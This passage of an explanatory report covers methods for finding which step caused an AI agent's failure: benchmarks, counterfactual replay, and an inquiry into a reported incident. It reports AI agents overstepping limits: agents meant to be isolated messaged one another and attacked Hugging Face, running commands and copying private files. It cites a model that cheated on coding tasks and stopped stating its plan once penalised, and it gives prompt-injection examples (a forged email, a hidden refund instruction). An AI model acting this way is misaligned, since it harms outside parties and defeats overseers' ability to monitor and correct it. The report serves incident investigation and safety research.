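For a run of 64 steps, binary search needs only six decisions, but one wrong decision early on permanently rules out the faulty step. None of the three methods is reliably best. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested them with GLM-5.2 on the Who&When benchmark. Binary search found the exact step in 31.5% of runs, and reading the whole transcript at once found it in 17.9%. Chen and colleagues found the reverse on their own benchmark, TraceElephant, where binary search scored 12.9% and reading all at once scored 28.1%.

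These methods treat the transcript as a sequence, but errors travel with data. An agent may misread a figure at step 5 that no other step uses until step 40. Graph methods record which steps used which earlier results, then follow the links back. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, built one called CHIEF, in which a language model does most of the work:

1. It divides the run into subtasks and links each step to the earlier results that the step used.
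2. It writes a description of what a correct result for each subtask would look like.
3. Starting from the end, it compares the actual results with these descriptions and narrows the search from subtask to agent to step.
4. It checks whether a suspect step received bad inputs. If so, it follows the data back to the step that first turned good inputs into a bad result.
5. It discards errors that a later step repaired.

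Deng and colleagues' own method, DeFA, also uses a graph. In their example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the two rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The ranking retrieved at step 12 contained the missing film, so the retrieval was sound and the error began at step 16.

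In the supplier payment, the links would usefully lead from the payment to the form and from the form to the forged email. But the agent copied the number accurately. Its mistake was to trust the email without checking the register, which the links would not show because the check never happened.

CHIEF and DeFA also assess whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed. They do this by having a language model reason about the transcript, without rerunning the agent.

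Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, narrow the search before a language model judges which step was faulty. They trained a program called DuoTrace on successful runs to score how unusual each step of a failed run looks. DuoTrace passes the most unusual fifth of the steps, along with the steps directly connected to them, to the language model. An unusual step isn't necessarily a mistake, and they use the scores only to choose candidates.

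### How often the methods are right

Most of this research starts from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Software generated the systems behind 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps each. People designed the systems behind the other 58, which average about 29. The best method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

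| Method, tested on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Step by step, GLM-5.2 | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Binary search, GLM-5.2 | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DuoTrace, followed by an attribution method called CORRECT | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The best of these methods finds the marked step about half the time. Long runs, such as those from hand-designed systems, are harder. DuoTrace with CORRECT found the step in 58.7% of runs from generated systems but 31.0% of those from hand-designed ones, and CHIEF found it in 52.0% and 29.3%, respectively.

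Stronger models help, but less than one might expect. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked several 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to identify the faulty step. The best score was 52% on the short runs and 39% on the long ones. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, so one run would change the long-run score by more than three percentage points.

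Near misses are common. When GLM-5.2 reads the whole transcript at once, it names the exact faulty step 17.9% of the time and comes within three steps 68.5% of the time. An answer that close could direct an investigator to the right part of a long transcript, but in a nine-step run the margin can cover most of the steps.

### Errors that researchers plant

Human labels are expensive and open to dispute. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids both problems by creating the errors. The software replays a successful run exactly up to some step, makes the agent commit an error there, and lets the run continue to failure. Because the researchers know where they put each error, they could label 12,326 failed runs. The runs come from 26 existing benchmarks and include tasks with images and video.

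Scores on this benchmark are much higher. DeFA found the faulty step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to recognise faulty steps from a language model's internal activity while the model reads a transcript. The program scored 91% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from that benchmark. When it was trained on a different set of failures, it scored 45% and 33% on the two parts of Who&When.

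One possible reason for the difference is that planted errors can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this with a simple word-counting classifier that looks at each step in isolation, so it cannot detect when a step contradicts an earlier one. It identified the planted error in all 311 runs of one of the benchmark's systems, a text-game agent, and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. The words it relied on most in the game included "already", "so" and "now".

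An even simpler clue in the game transcripts was that the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points.

A ranking based on planted failures may mislead investigators, who deal with natural ones. On a third benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier scored 66% on planted failures, compared with 48% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only 20% on natural failures, compared with GPT-4.1's 55%. The type of task may explain part of the difference, because all the programming failures in that test were planted and most of the natural failures came from another kind of task. Still, anyone choosing a tool for real incidents should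 ask for its score on natural failures alone.

### What a fuller record adds

Who&When's transcripts contain what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a record. In the supplier payment example, if the record contains the form but not the email, nobody can tell whether the agent invented the account number or copied it.

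TraceElephant consists of 220 failed runs from three systems, with the full inputs, the tools' results and a description of each system. Chen and colleagues let a model search these files and gave it progressively less to read.

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the system description | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
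| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that full records raised the model's accuracy in identifying the marked step from 17% to 30%, a relative gain of 76%. The model also had the correct answer to each task, and without it, accuracy fell to 26%. An investigator usually knows what should have happened, so the 30% figure is probably fairer for this purpose.

### When experts disagree about the step

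All these scores measure agreement with labels, which are only as reliable as the people or procedure that produced them. Before TraceElephant's annotators discussed the hard cases, their agreement was 0.64 on the faulty step and 0.72 on the responsible agent, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

In and colleagues think searching for a single right answer is a mistake. They had three experts independently examine 289 failed runs and mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure.

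| Who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three experts | 16.2% |
| Two of them | 27.8% |
| One of them | 56.1% |

In one of their examples, one analyst expects an agent to search the web first, so she marks as faulty the step where it began writing code. Another analyst considers code a reasonable start and marks a later step. They disagree about what a competent agent would have done, and rereading the transcript won't settle that. But the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so the table overstates how much they would disagree about the most important one.

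Part of the disagreement also comes from the run itself, which can have several but-for causes. Omissions add to the disagreement because they don't occur at a definite step. The agent in the supplier payment could have checked the register when it read the email, when it filled in the form, or just before it passed the form on, so an annotator who has to choose one step can defend any of the three.

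Some disagreements, though, are about what would have happened, and those have an answer even if nobody knows it. In and colleagues conclude that language models are much better at attribution than Who&When suggests, because the models' varied answers resemble the experts'. This resemblance shows that the models make reasonable suggestions, but not that either group has found the cause.

Language models can also influence the human labels used to test them. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators saw suggestions from three language models before choosing a step, and did not have to test their choice by running anything. This help is understandable, since the transcripts were long, averaging about 120 steps in one group. But the suggestions may have swayed the annotators, so a model's high score against these labels may partly reflect agreement with other models.

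### The agent's own account

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can omit what influenced them. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put a hint in the prompt of a multiple-choice question and examined the cases where it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. These rates may not apply to a current payments agent, because newer models have replaced both and an exam hint differs from a forged email. They do show that an omission is weak evidence, so the email may have caused the agent's action even if the agent's reasoning never mentions it.

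Statements in an agent's reasoning can be good evidence. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), a model that cheated on programming tasks often wrote that it planned to cheat, and a second model caught more of the cheating when it could read this reasoning as well as the actions. But when the researchers penalised such statements in training, the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. The value of the reasoning as evidence therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

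Xu and Gao's experiment with the text-game agent supports the same conclusion. When they deleted the agent's reasoning from the transcripts, the accuracy of three untrained judges fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. The reasoning clearly helped the judges locate the error, though a planted error may leave more obvious signs in the reasoning than a natural one.

Suppose the payments agent wrote, "The register may have a different number, but the email looks genuine." If the tool calls show that the agent never opened the register, this sentence is strong evidence that the agent could have checked it but went ahead without doing so. A general statement such as "I verified the supplier's details" is not evidence of a check until the record confirms it.

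An agent's explanation after a failure is weaker evidence than the transcript itself. The model produces the explanation largely by reading the transcript, as any other model could, so it is closer to another attempt to find the faulty step than to a memory of what happened.

A model's internal activity may contain information about an error that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models as the models read transcripts. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in 14% at best. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that the information is present in the models but missing from their answers. However, the classifiers were trained on labelled runs, so they may instead have learned regularities in the benchmark, as Xu and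 Gao's did.

### Labels as a shortlist

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise the most basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that nobody can tell from reading a finished transcript whether a step caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. This objection applies even to a label that every expert accepts.

The best-known taxonomy of agent failures is MAST, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes as 14 kinds of failure found across more than 1,600 transcripts, including bad system design, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking. MAST's developers noted that failures of checking are also frequent in runs that succeed. So even if an agent in a failed run did not verify its result, that may not explain the failure.

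A missing check may explain a failure even when successful runs lack it too. An agent that never opens the supplier register will pay most invoices correctly and lose money only when someone forges an email. Skipping the register is a cause of that loss, even though the agent also skipped it in a thousand successful payments. To find out whether a missing check caused a failure, an investigator has to add it and see whether the outcome changes.

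Taxonomies are more useful for deciding what to fix across many runs, but models apply them unreliably. On Who&When Pro, DeFA identified the right kind of failure in at most 41% of runs, about half as often as it found the right step.

A reasonable reply to the objection is that labels are easy to produce and only have to be good enough to choose what to test. There is some evidence that they are good enough. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a program that rewrites an agent's instructions, and the agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the program ran without them. This gain suggests the diagnoses were useful, though advice can improve future runs without identifying what caused a particular failure.

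Chen and colleagues had a model choose candidate steps by reading the transcript and then re-run the system from those points. This raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%. The small gain is weak evidence against re-running, because the score measures agreement with annotators. If re-running had revealed a cause that the annotators missed, the benchmark would have counted it as an error.

If a shortlist omits the faulty step, nobody will test that step. On one of TraceElephant's systems, ReCast's top five candidates included the marked step in 78% of runs, and its first choice was right in 36%. But another method's top five included the marked step in 75% of runs, even though its first choice was right in only 19%, which suggests that five guesses cover much of a typical run there. Combining models from different developers is probably a better safeguard, since In and colleagues found that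 this matched the experts' rankings better than asking one model several times.

### Almost no people in the data

Nearly all of this work assigns fault only to software. Jin and colleagues state that they consider only a model's actions as candidates for the faulty step. TraceElephant's rule about missed checks would also fit a human approver, but the checkers in its transcripts are programs.

*TRACE* (2026) is one partial exception, because it looks for faults in the material an agent relies on. In one of its planted faults, a payments agent's instruction file gives the ordinary route for invoices under $50,000, although company policy has lowered the limit to $25,000. The agent therefore sends a $45,000 invoice by the ordinary route. The label identifies the outdated file, which is closer to the real cause than any of the agent's steps, but it doesn't identify the person who should have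 updated the file.

Some of the runs in *TRAJDEBUG* come from τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which the customer can also take actions, but a language model plays the customer. CockpitHAT, a method for systems of agents in cockpits, uses dialogue as evidence. Deng and colleagues tested it only on the usual benchmarks, where the faulty step is always an agent's.

Accident investigators tend to blame the operator, but these methods can't name the operator at all. If a company ran one of them on the supplier payment, it would select one of the agent's steps, even if the clerk had been careless or the 20 seconds the company allowed had been too short. Adding the approval to the transcript as a step would let the methods name the clerk, but the model would then also need information about what the form showed and how long the clerk had to read it. No published score measures how well the model would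 judge a person's step.

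## Replaying an agent's run with one thing changed

After reading a transcript, an investigator may suspect that a particular step caused the failure. To test this, they can restore the run to just before that step, change one thing, and let the agent continue. This kind of test is an *executed counterfactual*.

Counting what failed runs have in common is a poor substitute for replaying them with one thing changed, because a feature that is common in failed runs may be just as common in all runs. In a benchmark of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through a service's response, but 84.6% of the benchmark's tasks used that route.

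The test has four steps:

1. Restore the *executable state* before the chosen step. This means everything needed to resume the run, including files, databases, the model's context and the state of running programs.
2. Let the agent continue with nothing changed. Repeat this many times and record how often it fails.
3. Restore the same state, change one thing, and let the agent continue. Repeat this as many times as before.
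4. Compare the two failure rates.

Investigators can change an observation, an action, an instruction or the history that the model sees. In the supplier payment case, they could replace the forged email with a genuine one, make the agent open the supplier register, add a line to its instructions, or delete an earlier message that praised the supplier. The agent then has to continue running from the change. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching documents, points out that editing a transcript without rerunning the agent can't show whether it would have recovered from a fault or passed it on.

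Suppose investigators restore the payments agent to the moment before it filled in the form. They leave the clerk out for now and count a run as failed if the forged account number ends up on the form. In this invented example, 18 of 20 unedited runs fail, compared with 5 of 20 when the investigators add an instruction to compare every new account number with the register. The difference is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, with a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20), or about 0.12, and a rough 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.88. The missing instruction clearly raised this agent's failure rate from this point, but 20 runs of each kind are too few to tell whether the effect was nearer 40 percentage points or 90.

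### Why the unedited runs matter

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt by chance. Without replays with nothing changed, an investigator would wrongly attribute that success to the change.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) replayed failed runs by agents working in the simulated back office of an online retailer. They gave 13 language models the transcripts of 62 failed runs and asked each model to name one step to change in each run and a replacement action. They then restored each run to that step and let the original agent continue five times from the replacement action and five times from its own action. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the unedited runs. But when Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps and changed nothing, the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

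The unedited runs have to start from the same step as the edited ones. In one failure, an agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but had not sent a satisfactory email about it. Nine of the models replaced the email, and at least four of five runs succeeded after each replacement, compared with one in five unedited runs. Another model changed the last refund, one step earlier, and all five runs failed. Three of five unedited runs from that step succeeded, so the change did harm. Compared only with the original failure, the change would have seemed to make no difference.

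Failed runs are more likely to succeed on replay by chance in some tasks than in others. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed failed runs of several agent systems with and without a local repair. In a system that solves school mathematics problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded without a repair and 49.4% with one, a gap that chance could explain. In a different system, which answers exam questions, the figures were 1.0% and 47.2%.

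A changed outcome doesn't prove that the fault is gone. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to find how often New Year's Eve was snowy in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The agents failed because the web pages they read did not contain the data. In a plain rerun, they gave the accepted answer of 30% but admitted relying on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the agents still lacked the data.

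### Asking about the one run that failed

The difference of 0.65 is an average over runs from the restored state, but the company will want to know whether the instruction would have prevented the failure in its own run. The arithmetic used earlier for the clerks gives a range. Out of every 20 runs, 18 fail without the instruction and 5 fail with it, so the instruction prevents at least 13 of the 18 failures (72%). It can't prevent more than 15 (83%), because only 15 in 20 runs succeed with it. If the original run was typical of runs from that point, the missing instruction was probably a but-for cause of the forged number reaching the form. The test can't show whether the instruction would have prevented this particular failure, and the small number of runs makes the range itself uncertain.

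To say more, an investigator needs Pearl's three-step procedure for counterfactuals about a particular case:

1. *Abduction*: use what happened to work out which random draws could have produced it.
2. *Action*: change one thing.
3. *Prediction*: run the process forward with the same draws.

This procedure needs *exact replay*, in which a restored run gets the same random draws as the original and repeats it step for step if nothing is edited. The 20-run comparison needs only *distributional replay*, in which each run gets fresh random draws but failures occur as often as they would have from the original state.

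When nobody saved the random draws, an investigator can try to infer them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does this by separating a model's choice of token into a fixed part and a random part. The fixed part is each possible token's score, the logarithm of its probability. The random part is an independent number drawn for each token from a bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. The *Gumbel-max* rule adds the two and picks the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. For a finished text, an investigator can draw random numbers that would have produced that text, then reuse them in a replay with one thing changed.

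Suppose the payments agent's failure depended on a single choice between copying the number and opening the register. The chance of copying is 0.90 without the instruction and 0.25 with it. Under the Gumbel-max rule, the draws that made the agent copy the number in the original run would make it copy again with the instruction in 0.25/0.90, or 28%, of cases. There is therefore a 72% chance that the instruction would have changed the choice.

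That is the lowest value in the range calculated earlier, because with two options the Gumbel-max rule changes as few choices as the probabilities allow. As with the long sequences of decisions, a different rule could fit the same probabilities equally well and might give 83%.

Sharing random numbers between the two runs also becomes less useful as they go on. Once the edited run produces a different word, the remaining draws apply to different choices, and the runs may have little in common after a few tool calls.

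### Why hosted models rarely repeat themselves

Most companies use models that run on a provider's servers, where exact replay is often impossible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests to one hosted model with the same *seed*, the number that starts a random-number generator. None of the four comparable responses matched, while all 34 did on a server they controlled. The hosted test was tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

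Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee an exact replay, because the load on a server can change its arithmetic. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that some of the newest models may not accept a temperature setting at all. Shah observed exact replay with a model that ran on a local machine with a fixed seed and handled one request at a time.

Conditions outside the model can also vary between runs. Luan and colleagues rebuilt the opening steps of 536 failed runs by feeding the agents recorded responses, and checked that every rebuilt step matched the original. They then let the agents continue live at temperature zero. The same failure recurred in 81% of these replays, compared with 68% of complete reruns. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

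Someone investigating a hosted agent will therefore usually have to settle for distributional replay, which still requires evidence that the restored state behaves like the original.

### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for every replay study to publish a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which unedited restored runs agree with the original run. For exact replay, this might be the share of runs that match step for step. For distributional replay, researchers would compare a specified measure, such as the failure rate, and decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept.

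They show why this is necessary with a test on 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. They saved each state, restored five copies of it, and confirmed that the copies matched the saved state byte for byte. They then continued running the copies and compared them with an uninterrupted live run.

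| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| States where the five copies disagreed with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| States where the restored run differed from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after restoring the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The seed determined the sequence of random numbers the software used. The live run was partway through that sequence, but each copy started from the beginning, so the copies all drew the same numbers, which differed from the live run's. The saved state did not include the position in the sequence, so comparing saved states could not have revealed the problem. Repeating all the earlier steps from the start also worked, because it used up the same random numbers.

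The final result was the same in every run because the program retried failed calls until they succeeded. An investigator who compared only outcomes would have found nothing wrong. For the same reason, the test doesn't show how often such differences would change what a real agent does.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published certificate in any of the replay methods they examined. Accident investigators also have only the run that failed, whereas a laboratory can keep a live run going for comparison. The best available check is to repeat the recorded actions from the start and compare every result with the record, as Canale and Soulis do before each change. Otherwise the company has to measure agreement on test runs beforehand.

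A matching replay is only known to match in what the investigator compared. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs of an agent that used simulated apps. They accepted a replay if its printed output, database changes and grade all matched the original. With the recorded settings, 42 replays matched, and 68 matched when they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction. Of the 29 replays that did not match at first, 25 differed in messages about when a login expired, and 24 of those had the same final database and grade as the original. The other four had real differences in the database that did not appear in the output or the grade.

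One run passed under both settings, but the two versions behaved differently when Liu and Lu added the same short program to the end of each. The program logged out and then used an earlier login. The app refused the next request in one version, because the two logins were the same, and accepted it in the other. The comparison had not covered which login the agent held.

### Four ways to edit the history

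Many explanations of agent failures concern what the agent had already seen or done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four edits that test these explanations, each made with the rest of the state restored. The examples below are for the supplier payment.

| Edit | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Healed history* | Correct a mistake the agent made with an earlier invoice | Whether the earlier error led to the later one |
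| *Provenance swap* | Keep the claim that the supplier has changed banks, but present it as the user's words | Whether the source of the claim mattered |
| *Placebo history* | Replace earlier invoices with harmless text of the same length | Whether the content mattered, or only the length |
| *Counterfactual injection* | Add a false statement to a run that had none | Whether such a statement can cause the failure |

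All four have precedents. In one they cite, researchers moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory, and the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. In another, researchers replaced most of an 80-round game with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

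Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed an experiment that would combine these edits with controls for length, but they have not run it. Their case for the certificate is based on the snapshot test and is a strong case for measuring restoration. It is not known how much measuring restoration would have changed the results of earlier studies.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's method locates the step by repeating decisions. It represents a run as a structural causal model. At each step, the AI model receives a state, samples an action from its probabilities, and gets a result, which becomes part of the next state. A rule scores the outcome at the end. An investigator can force a different action, replace a result, edit the history, or substitute another model from some step onwards, but the basic operation is to *resample*, which means having the same model decide again from the same state.

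If resampling a step often turns a failed run into a successful one, the outcome depended on what the agent happened to decide at that step or later. But resampling an early step also resamples every later one, including the crucial decision, so an irrelevant early step can appear important. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step at which resampling still makes a statistically detectable difference, and calls it the *point of commitment*.

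In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Resampling either the lookup or the decision can rescue the run, because the agent then decides again. Resampling a later step can't, because the agent has already decided, so the rule picks the decision.

Not every task has such a clear point. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a related experiment that put steps from successful runs into an agent's history. In tasks such as working out a molecule's structure, early steps barely helped, but success jumped when the agent received the last few. In building a program that predicts chemical properties, success rose gradually from the start.

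The rule also has two weaknesses as a guide to causes. More runs make smaller effects detectable, so the point of commitment can move later even though nothing about the failure has changed. And if the clerk's approval counts as a step, it becomes the point of commitment once there are enough runs to detect its effect, even if the clerk would reject only one forgery in ten. The rule then picks out the last party with any chance of preventing the loss, which is what critics fault accident boards for doing.

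For failures that need several errors, Shah estimates Shapley values to divide the effect among the steps. In one test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, which each did 30% of the time when resampled. Keeping both errors always gave a bad outcome, and resampling both steps gave one 9% of the time, so the effect to divide was 0.91. Each step's exact share is (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Resampling one step at a time would give 0.91 for the first and 0.70 for the second, which total far more than the whole effect.

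Shah validated the method only on two small artificial models with known answers. This shows that the calculations work, but not that the method finds the right step in a real agent's run.

### DoVer and REFLECT

Two other methods, *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), start with a language model's guess about which step was faulty and then test it.

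| | DoVer | REFLECT |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The plan, or an instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent | The conversation, by adding a repair message that fits the diagnosis |
| How it uses the result | To confirm or reject the guess | To choose the faulty step more accurately |
| What it found | 18% to 49% of edited attempts succeeded, depending on the benchmark | The most accurate location of errors on four benchmarks, among methods using the same model to examine the runs |

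DoVer runs each edited attempt three times. It treats a guess as confirmed if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the change but make little progress. One refuted guess was that an agent could not find a file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it had already done, and the run failed as before.

Between 29% and 67% of the attempts were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the edited instructions. In one case, an agent was instructed to go straight to the bottom of a web page, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. Ma and colleagues later added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases. So if a change fails to fix a run, that is only weak evidence that the suspected step was harmless.

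DoVer's success rates include runs that would have succeeded anyway. Its highest rate, 49%, came from the same mathematics system and benchmark on which Huang and colleagues saw 42% of failed runs succeed when rerun with no repair. The two studies may have used different models, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't reliably isolate the effect of DoVer's repairs, but much of its best result could be due to chance.

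REFLECT uses harmless messages and repairs at the wrong step as controls. But according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it runs the repairs being tested at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repair.

### What the edit leaves unchanged

Editing the history changes what the agent sees but doesn't undo what has already happened. Suppose the payments agent had saved the forged number in the supplier register before it filled in the form. Investigators delete the email from the history and resume the run from that point. The agent checks the register, finds the forged number, and fails as before. The investigators might conclude that the email made no difference, even though the number in the register came from it.

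This edit measures the email's *direct effect*, given the state of the world at that moment. To measure its *total effect*, investigators must restore the run to a point before the email arrived, or correct the register as well. The difference can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began with correct code, but 36.5% when they started from the results of their own earlier work.

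Step-by-step replay can also miss faults in the scaffold. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines commands that change on their way from the model to the computer, for example because software misreads a punctuation mark. Resampling the model's decision won't repair such a fault. The better test holds the model's commands fixed and repairs the software between the model and the computer. This repair turned 137 of the 173 failures with an altered command into successes, and none of the 187 without one.

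### Effects that cancel or combine

A change can rescue some runs and ruin others. If 10 of 20 runs fail with or without it, the change may have done nothing, or it may have rescued ten and ruined ten. The kind of repair that worked so well on Huang and colleagues' exam-question system also reduced the share of that system's successful runs that stayed successful, from 98.0% to 91.7%. Equal failure rates therefore don't show that the change would have made no difference to a particular run.

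Canale and Soulis found five failures that none of the 13 models could repair with a single action. Those runs may have contained two errors, each enough to cause failure, or the models' suggestions may just have been poor. Ma and colleagues found failures that any one of several changes could repair, so a successful repair doesn't show that the investigator has found the only cause.

Testing combinations of steps quickly increases the number of runs needed. The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's benchmark average 66 steps. At 20 unedited and 20 edited runs per step, testing every step would take 2,640 runs, and there are 2,145 possible pairs of steps. Halving the width of the interval in the supplier payment example would take four times as many runs. Investigators therefore still need to read transcripts to choose what to test.

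Rare failures are harder still. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred in at least four of five unedited replays, but a real incident may have been a one-off. Suppose the payments agent puts the forged number on the form in 2% of unedited runs and 0.5% of edited ones. The edit would prevent three quarters of the failures, but investigators would need about 860 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

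The replays must also avoid repeating the harm. Investigators can't send real money to a forger 20 times, so they must connect the agent to copies of the bank, the register and the mailbox. Those copies must return realistic responses to requests that the original agent never made. Shah's method doesn't cover tools with real side effects, and its demonstrations use simulated tools.

### The approver inside the run

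The example so far stopped when the agent passed the form to the clerk. To find out whether a change would have prevented the loss, investigators have to continue the run through the clerk's decision, but they can't restore the clerk to an earlier state. They can hold that decision fixed, model it, or have another person or a program make it.

Suppose they instead test a change that makes the agent show the supplier's old account number beside the new one. The forged number still reaches the form in 18 of 20 runs. In the invented trial described earlier, 36 of 40 clerks approved the forgery on the original form, and 8 of 40 approved it when the form also showed the old number.

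| Treatment of the clerk | Loss rate, original form | Loss rate, old number shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed at "approve" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Modelled on the trial of clerks | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Replaced by a program that checks every number against the register | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Holding the approval fixed assumes that the clerk would have approved whatever the form showed. That is reasonable if the change leaves the form looking the same, such as when the agent puts the old account number in the usual box. It is a serious mistake if the change was supposed to work by alerting the clerk. If the edited agent asks the clerk a question, holding the approval fixed is impossible, because the record contains no answer.

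Modelling the clerk assumes that the clerk resembled the people in the trial and that the model includes everything relevant that the change affects. For example, a trial of separate forms wouldn't reveal that clerks stop reading a warning after seeing it 200 times. Modelling is still usually the best of the three choices, as long as investigators report how the result varies with the approval rates they assume.

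Replacing the clerk with another person repeats the substitution test, with all its difficulties. A program is cheaper but may catch far more than a person would. In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis had language models watch runs as they happened and approve or replace each irreversible action. The five models intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 failing runs, while most of Anthropic's human testers let a dangerous command through. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but an investigator who replaced the clerk with such a model would probably overestimate how many forgeries the clerk would catch, which would make the agent's form seem hardly to matter.

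The same experiment gives a reason not to judge an approver by what an investigator can find later. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, improved success on the failing runs by 45 percentage points when it was given the complete transcript and told that the run had failed, but by 31 points when it had to act during the run, before the outcome was known. Three other models showed no clear gap, so the difference may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. A clerk with 20 seconds and no transcript had much less information than any of these models.

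## Investigating real incidents caused by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. During the test, about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate began exchanging messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private files.

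Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the other, written by three people outside the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had read theirs and drew on it, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independently written accounts.

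### Six days and seven questions

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They charged no fee, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but could request data and interview staff. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

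They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions. None of them covers what people at OpenAI did. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company responded. Critics fault accident boards for focusing first on the operator. This inquiry had the opposite problem, because its terms excluded almost all human causes.

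OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

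### Why the agents attacked

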